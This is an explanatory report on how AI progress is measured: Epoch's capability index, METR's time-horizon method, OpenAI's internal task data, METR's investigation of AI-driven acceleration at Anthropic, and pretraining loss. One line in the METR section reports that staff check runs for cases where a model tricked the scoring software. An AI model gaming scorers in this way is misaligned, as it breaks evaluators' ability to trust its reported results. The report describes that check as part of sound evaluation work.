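One reply was that the ECI and METR's time horizon have a correlation of 0.85, which would be surprising if both were arbitrary. Lewis agreed that this supports the idea of a general capability that makes models better at most things. But you can't tell much about the size of the steps from a high correlation. The numbers from 1 to 10 are evenly spaced, yet they have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, which grow further apart.

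Another reader pointed out that the time horizon grows along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step. This scale is convenient, but it doesn't settle whether capability grows in proportion to the time horizon, which would mean progress is accelerating dramatically, or to its logarithm, which would mean progress is roughly steady.

The most practical reply was that capability has many dimensions and the exact shape of any one curve often doesn't matter. If nearly every measure shows rapid improvement, a government or company can prepare for more capable models without knowing whether the true rate has doubled. This seems right for many decisions, but it is less helpful for judging whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, because that question is about a change in the rate.

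### Which claims about speed survive

Stretching or squeezing an index's scale does not affect claims that depend only on the order of the models. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that models typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. Errors in the scores could still change either figure.

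Lags measured in months are also safe. CAISI's statement that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like a model released eight months earlier only requires that the two models be about equally capable, however much capability those eight months represent.

The same is true of the resources needed to reach a given level. Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Compute has a true zero and equal units, so "six times less" is meaningful even if the ECI's steps are uneven. The estimate still depends on Epoch's statistical model.

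Observers can also compare how quickly two developers cover the same part of the scale. If one needed six months to get from 140 to 150 and another needed twelve, the first moved faster over that stretch, regardless of how much capability those ten points represent.

The claim that progress in general has doubled in speed is much weaker, because it compares different parts of the scale. In Epoch's simulations, its method reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. This makes it useful as a warning, but the speed-up it detects is in ECI points, not necessarily in progress generally. The ECI and the time horizon both seemed to accelerate in 2024, but Lewis argues that the same distortion may affect both measures, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation.

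Comparing developers can help to tell a real acceleration from a distorted scale. Suppose one developer's scores start to rise faster in 2024, when it reaches 140, and a competitor's do so in 2026, when it also reaches 140. Both sped up at the same score, so the scale is a likely cause. If both speed up in 2024, one at 140 and the other at 125, the scale is a much less likely cause, and a new research method that both adopted is a better explanation.

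Even then, observers would have to rule out changes in release schedules, because a developer that starts releasing its models sooner will seem to speed up on any scale. Anthropic's own version of the ECI can avoid this problem because it includes the company's unreleased models.

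## METR's time horizon: a unit readers can understand

A score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to readers who don't know the scale. METR's time horizon instead measures ability in hours of skilled human work. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The unit is so easy to understand that many readers take the figures more literally than METR does.

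### From successes and failures to hours

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks that METR used until May 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs faster on graphics chips, takes about eight hours. Software scores every answer.

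METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and times them. It usually collects about four attempts per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

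METR then runs the model six times on each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It chooses the test setup on a separate, smaller set of tasks, and its staff check the results for runs in which the model tricked the scoring software. Finally, it fits the same kind of S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

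ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours. A higher α means a more capable model, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which p is one half.

Suppose a model attempts five tasks 20 times each:

| Human time | Successful runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 of 20 (90%) | 9 to 1 |
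| 1 hour | 15 of 20 (75%) | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 5 of 20 (25%) | 1 to 3 |
| 64 hours | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 to 9 |

Each time the task becomes four times longer, the odds of success fall by a factor of three. These results lie exactly on the curve with α = 1.10 and β = 0.55, though real ones would scatter around it. The 50% horizon is 4 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve gives for tasks of about 42 minutes. Both 4 hours and 42 minutes are therefore accurate horizons for this model, at different success rates.

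### Why the unit caught on

Percentage scores had not produced a long trend line. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in 2025, new tests soon saturated, and scores on their harder replacements were not comparable with the old ones. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that GPT-2 could do tasks that took programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that took them about three hours, or 5,400 times as long. A percentage could not show this increase, because any test easy enough for GPT-2 would be far too easy for GPT-5.

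METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the doubling time for models released since 2024 at about three and a half months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older rate.

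The chart reached people who had never followed test scores. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how Wall Street investors study it for signs of a slowdown and how OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the longest horizon.

### What an hour on this scale means

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

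A model with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do a day's work in someone's job. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less time. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve dealing with colleagues and deciding what needs doing. When METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, it found similar exponential trends but different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

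The 50% success rate is also easy to misread because it is an average across tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who retries a failed task may therefore have much less than an even chance of success.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since software engineers need reliable tools. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but does not estimate one for 99%. That would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If one task in a hundred were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 99%.

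### Running out of hard tasks

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the data were compatible with both almost no progress since GPT-5.2 and a tenfold jump.

The interval was wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. Suppose a stronger model succeeds in 18 of 20 runs on the 64-hour task in the table above, and almost always on the four shorter ones. If its odds of success fall to a third each time task length quadruples, its horizon is 1,024 hours. If they fall to a ninth, it is 256 hours. Both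 curves predict success rates of at least 96% on the shorter tasks, so a few dozen runs would hardly be enough to distinguish them. If the model succeeded in every run, the results would set no upper limit, because a longer horizon would always fit them slightly better.

Here, small changes to the task set can change the estimate substantially. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

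Marcus replied that METR's tasks were far from exhausted if models had to succeed 80% of the time. This is a good point, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, and METR had harder tasks than that. The 80% figures also make the progress of early 2026 look less dramatic. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6 was far above the recent trend at 50% but roughly on it at 80%. At least part of the jump was probably noise.

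Longer tasks would solve the problem, but having people attempt them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work to do it. METR therefore estimates most of the human times for its longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times.

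### How modelling choices move the estimate

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight-line relationship with one that could bend, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. So going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for a developer than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Much of the progress from GPT-4, at 4 minutes, to OpenAI's o1, at 40, fell within that flatter range. Equal gains in time horizon, like equal gains in index points, therefore may not be equal gains in capability.

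The human times are uncertain too. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small sample of people, biased towards its own peers. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than typical, by about as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

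The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon 2.3 times too long does not change how quickly horizons double, but one that grows with task length would, and ErnestScribbler could not rule that out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. The latest models' horizons would then be too low, and progress would have been faster than the chart shows.

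### The estimates of November 2026

METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

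This was faster than at least one of METR's own staff had expected. Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her median forecast in January for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR published a horizon of a 40-hour work week, right at that upper figure, with six weeks of the year left.

The human completion times for the longer tasks METR added are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon of a week is therefore less reliable than GPT-4's four minutes, which METR could check by timing several people in an afternoon.

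METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that a model with a horizon of a week on checkable work can still fail at work that an evaluator does in its own research, though they cover only two kinds of task, and the first depends on the taste of one organisation's staff.

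### OpenAI's figures from real work

Developers can observe what happens when their own staff give agents real tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, without timing anyone. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains that an AI system examined the sessions. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and it has since updated this method. Mistakes by the AI judge could raise or lower the figures, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished may contain errors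 that take people considerable effort to fix.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the September report counted as successes in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

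We can use METR's curve to convert the figures in the table into a rough horizon. If we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. Two groups of tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the October figure is clearly far below a work week.

### Naam's objection

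In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares them with the data from OpenAI and a similar chart published by Google DeepMind. At 80% success, Naam puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

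Naam estimated the benchmark side of this comparison, which METR did not measure, from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate uses a rule of thumb that every five points on the index doubles the 80% horizon, which gives roughly 9 hours for the comparison with OpenAI and 6 hours for the one with Google. In the chart of METR's results that Naam reproduces, the longest 80% horizon is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview. This is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so the gap does not depend on the rule of thumb.

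Much of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure task time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and it estimates, as Naam acknowledges, that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the work, a nine-hour task on METR's scale could be a one-hour task on OpenAI's. With the full tenfold difference, Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 would shrink to about 3 and 4.

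METR explains the rest of the gap much as Naam does: real work is messier than a benchmark. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, as in the maintainers' review of SWE-bench Verified patches, success rates were much lower when people judged the whole result. The two sides therefore largely agree on why the gap exists, but they differ more on how useful the benchmark figures are. Naam thinks forecasters should now rely on workplace data, while METR still treats its tasks as informative about progress and is adding messier ones.

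Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A researcher who gave agents only well-defined four-hour jobs in March may have given them vaguer ones by October, in which case the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability. METR avoids this problem by giving old and new models the same tasks, so its data are better for judging the speed of progress, while OpenAI's are better for judging how much work an agent can take over today.

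### What hours reveal and what they hide

Naam could make this objection only because METR had chosen a unit that exists outside its test. Readers can compare a claim about four-hour tasks with their experience of office work, which they can't do with a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In this respect, they can learn more from the time horizon than from the other metrics. Because the time horizon disagreed with OpenAI's data, outsiders learned something about both.

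The familiarity of hours also makes some errors harder to notice. Readers who see two models score 95% and 96% can guess that the test has become too easy, but if they see 6 hours and 12 hours, they will probably conclude that the second model is twice as good, even though METR's test was near its limit too. The unit also doesn't show whether the hours are a contractor's or an expert's, a difference that could amount to a factor of ten.

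The horizon is much better at showing progress over several years than at ranking the leading developers. An error by a factor of two hardly matters next to the growth from two seconds to a work week, but it can reverse the order of two rival models. METR's list also has gaps. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

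## Claude models inside Anthropic: what public scores showed and missed

Outsiders can usually only guess how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its released ones. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed enough about its Claude models to provide dates and a few numbers for this gap.

### Fifteen weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the model's scores on 7 April. Mythos Preview led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks in Anthropic's own table. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that only selected partners got access, because Anthropic considered the model so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card without selling the model.

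Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June (according to a wiki, mythos.one), 15 weeks after its staff first got Mythos Preview. Anthropic published no scores for Mythos Preview during the first six of those weeks. During the other nine, outsiders could read its scores but most could not run it, so any ranking that required public access had to leave it out. METR and Epoch AI did get to test the model before its release.

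Even in June, the public did not have access to everything Anthropic had. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which remained restricted, but routes risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A test of Fable 5's hacking skills might therefore have measured Opus 4.8 instead.

### The gap in capability

The AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a rough idea of how much better the internal model was. Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the trend. Someone who looked only at generally available models that spring would have concluded that Anthropic was improving at its usual pace and underestimated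 its progress by about four months.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into METR's time horizon, which rises from 12 hours to 87. METR could not check the 87-hour figure because it was far above the range its tasks could measure.

Anthropic then built up a new lead over its released models. Between July and October it finished training three more internal models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

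Model 2 shows how a general index can miss progress. Anthropic's August risk report put it only 1.5 AECI points ahead, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guesses that the results may differ because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a broad range of skills. If so, the AECI understates how useful the model is for building the next one.

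The same test suggests that the 15-week figure is too short for this kind of work. Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, scored worse on the test than Mythos Preview, so in June the public may still not have had a model that matched Mythos Preview at it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they had access to information including benchmark scores for internal models, data on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share relevant information because it was too sensitive.

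METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The range reflects the judgement of most METR staff on the project, though they had disagreements.

METR also reported a narrower statistical estimate that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

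According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, both underestimated Anthropic's pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If we apply that share to the AECI estimate, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, instead of 1.9 times.

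Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

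### How the AECI differs from Epoch's index

Anthropic adapted Epoch's software and added its own tests. The resulting index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

A score of 160 on the AECI does not mean the same as 160 on Epoch's index. The internal and public results overlap little, so a small amount of data determines how hard Anthropic's tests appear relative to everyone else's. If those data are misleading, every model score that depends on them will be too high or too low. The AECI is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic's internal models are ahead of OpenAI's. It is better for comparing Anthropic's models with its earlier ones, because an error that raises all their scores equally does not affect the rate of improvement.

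Anthropic's internal benchmarks are private, but unlike with CAISI's PortBench, the developer being tested has the questions. Even if Anthropic never trains on them, its researchers may prefer methods that happen to do well on them. The AECI would then rise faster than the models' general ability.

To detect a change of pace, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divides the second slope by the first. For example, if the first line rose by 13.6 points a year and the second by 25.8, the ratio would be 1.9. The ratio can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. The method also relies on AECI points being equal steps in capability, an assumption Gregory Lewis disputes for all such measures.

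METR acknowledges several of these problems in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. METR warns that the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Either could make the acceleration look too large. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the AECI had at times understated growth in real-world impact, so the estimate could instead be too low.

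### What the newest internal models add

Before METR's report, Anthropic published its own estimate, 1.7 times the earlier rate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Globaia notes that METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, it amounts to less than 3 AECI points after a year, and 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval. The internal models matter more for deciding whether Anthropic's progress had sped up or jumped once.

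Suppose Anthropic had been gaining 14 points a year. If that rate had doubled in October 2025, Anthropic would have been 7 points above its old trend by April 2026. A single 7-point jump that April would have put it in the same place, so nobody could have told the two apart when Mythos Preview appeared. By October 2026, a lasting doubling would have put Anthropic 14 points above the old trend, while a single jump would have left it 7 points above.

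Models 2, 3 and 4 are useful because they fall in those later months. thezvi argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out. An estimate that progress became 1.9 times as fast supports this argument. The old rate was 13.6 points a year, so after a year at the faster rate Anthropic would be about 12 points above the old trend, roughly twice the jump at Mythos Preview.

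### A larger model, a new method or help from AI

Anthropic may have progressed faster because it trained a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models, larger than Opus. If size explained the jump, Anthropic's progress might later slow towards its old pace. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation, since it stayed close to the old trend.

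METR's finding on compute counts against a single jump from size, but not decisively, because a developer's total compute can grow at a steady rate while more of it goes into one big model. The results of later models are also hard to reconcile with a single jump. In July, Claude Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 on Epoch's public index, although it cost much less to use. But Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 partly on the outputs of a larger model, in which case the larger model would account for part of its score.

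Outsiders would need to know each model's size and training compute to settle this. If Anthropic's models improved faster even when their size and compute stayed the same, one larger model could not explain the faster improvement.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different reading, in which the change is already visible in the public ECI data and resembles one at OpenAI in 2024. This contradicts the view that outsiders needed Anthropic's internal scores to see it. The resemblance also weakens the case that AI must be responsible, because developers have sped up before for other reasons.

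Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and which OpenAI introduced that September. Since then the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. A new training method alone can apparently double the rate of progress, at least on tests like these. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

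Anthropic may also have been catching up. Naam converted Anthropic's AECI scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, and found that it was roughly on the industry's trend. The conversion is uncertain because the link between the two indices is weak. If the conversion is about right, Mythos Preview was a big step for Anthropic but a normal one for the leading developers as a group.

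METR's account is closer to nostalgebraist's than it might seem. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI as of October 2026, but says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The explanations imply different rates of progress in 2027. If a new training method was responsible, the rate should rise once and then stay steady, as seems to have happened after 2024. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should slow when it reaches the other leading developers. But if AI is responsible, the rate should keep rising as the models get better at research, unless something else limits progress. METR saw no strong evidence of such a limit for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and isn't confident.

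Anthropic could also test the effect of AI directly by giving some research teams an older model for a few weeks and comparing their results with those of similar teams that kept the newest one. Anthropic would lose some research time, and a few weeks might be too short to show the full effect.

### What readers must take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

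Readers therefore have to trust that Anthropic's internal scores are accurate, that its unpublished tests measure something useful, and that METR has correctly interpreted evidence they cannot see. Trusting METR's interpretation is the hardest, because METR says much of that evidence fits several explanations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

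That judgement should be taken seriously because METR has criticised Anthropic before and accepts no payment for its evaluations. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and objected to a staff survey's small sample and wording. However, METR relies on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them.

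Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding training methods, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

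### Academic studies of older models

Most research papers on AI test models well behind the best ones on sale. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. For each paper they could score, they used Epoch's index to compare the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That is about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year.

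These figures depend heavily on when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. The estimated dates may be too late, which would make the main figure too high. But researchers careful enough to record a date may be more likely to choose a recent model, in which case the smaller figure would be too low for the literature as a whole.

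Some papers lag because researchers tested a developer's cheaper model, such as GPT-4o-mini, when a better one was available. Many also leave out important settings. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% report whether reasoning was on or off. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise the study tested a cheap model without tools.

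Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that the papers' findings are wrong, since a newer model might fail at the same tasks. They measure the distance only to the best public model. In May 2026, anyone using such a study to infer what Anthropic's best system could do would have had to allow for several more months of progress because of Mythos Preview.

### An evaluator's access and a public contest

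A contest such as CASP publishes its targets and results, so anyone can check the scores and compare the entrants. But each entrant decides which system to submit, and the results don't show what happened between rounds. In its investigation, METR saw internal models that Anthropic had not entered in any public ranking, along with data on how the company's research had changed over time, but the public received only the conclusions and a small part of the evidence. Because METR examined only Anthropic, its report does not show whether the company was ahead of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

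To enter a contest, a developer has to do little more than prepare an entry and risk an embarrassing score. At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI and Google kept nearly all the details of their models secret. For METR, by contrast, two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and explaining data, and the company had to let outsiders see information that competitors would value.

This makes the terms of access hard to negotiate. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes a separate October 2026 arrangement that lets six METR employees use Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could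 publish. Experts also told Reuters they worried about the evaluators' independence because the companies choose them.

Regular access would show whether the gap between internal and released models was growing, which neither a contest nor a single investigation can do. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for judging risks from misalignment than reports on one model at its public release.

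Evaluators could combine this with some of the advantages of a contest by giving the same secret tasks to each developer's best internal model on fixed dates and publishing only the scores and the computing budget. Developers would not have to reveal how they trained their models, but the scores would show how they compared with their competitors, so a developer that expected to come last would have good reason to refuse.

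## Pretraining loss: whether anyone can read abilities from it

METR could publish little of the evidence it saw at Anthropic. On 22 November 2026, seventeen days after METR's report, OpenAI voluntarily released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers almost never share these figures. Microsoft followed with a figure for one of its models, and Anthropic published a series on 4 December.

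Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, produces a base model that has learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then train the base model further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers can measure it without writing test questions or judging answers.

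### How a developer calculates the loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. To measure the loss, a developer takes text that the model has not trained on and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average loss per token, or log-perplexity, is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

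Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave them. Suppose a text begins "After dinner she" and continues "paid the bill", and each word is one token:

| Word | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| paid | 25% | 1.39 |
| the | 50% | 0.69 |
| bill | 80% | 0.22 |

The losses add up to 2.30, so the average is 0.77. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 100% would score 0. One confident mistake can raise the average a lot. If the model had given "bill" a probability of only 1%, the loss on that word would have been 4.61 and the average 2.23.

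Perplexity is e^L, or about 2.2 in the original example, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely words. People often say "perplexity" when they mean its logarithm.

A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because a compression program needs fewer bits to store words the model gave a high probability. The model gave the three words a joint probability of 25% × 50% × 80%, or 10%, so an ideal program could store them in 3.3 bits, compared with 104 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as building a better compressor.

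### The figures OpenAI published

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training data. Pachocki gave approximate figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. The last column converts each loss to a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

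| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The improvement from 37% to 47% in four years applies to every token, so it compounds over longer text. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text about 10 billion times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.99 does.

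Pachocki's case for using pretraining loss begins with the view that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining and that later training mainly draws them out. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could reason productively in writing before it answered, which led OpenAI to build its reasoning models. OpenAI had also been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get one groundbreaking result after another.

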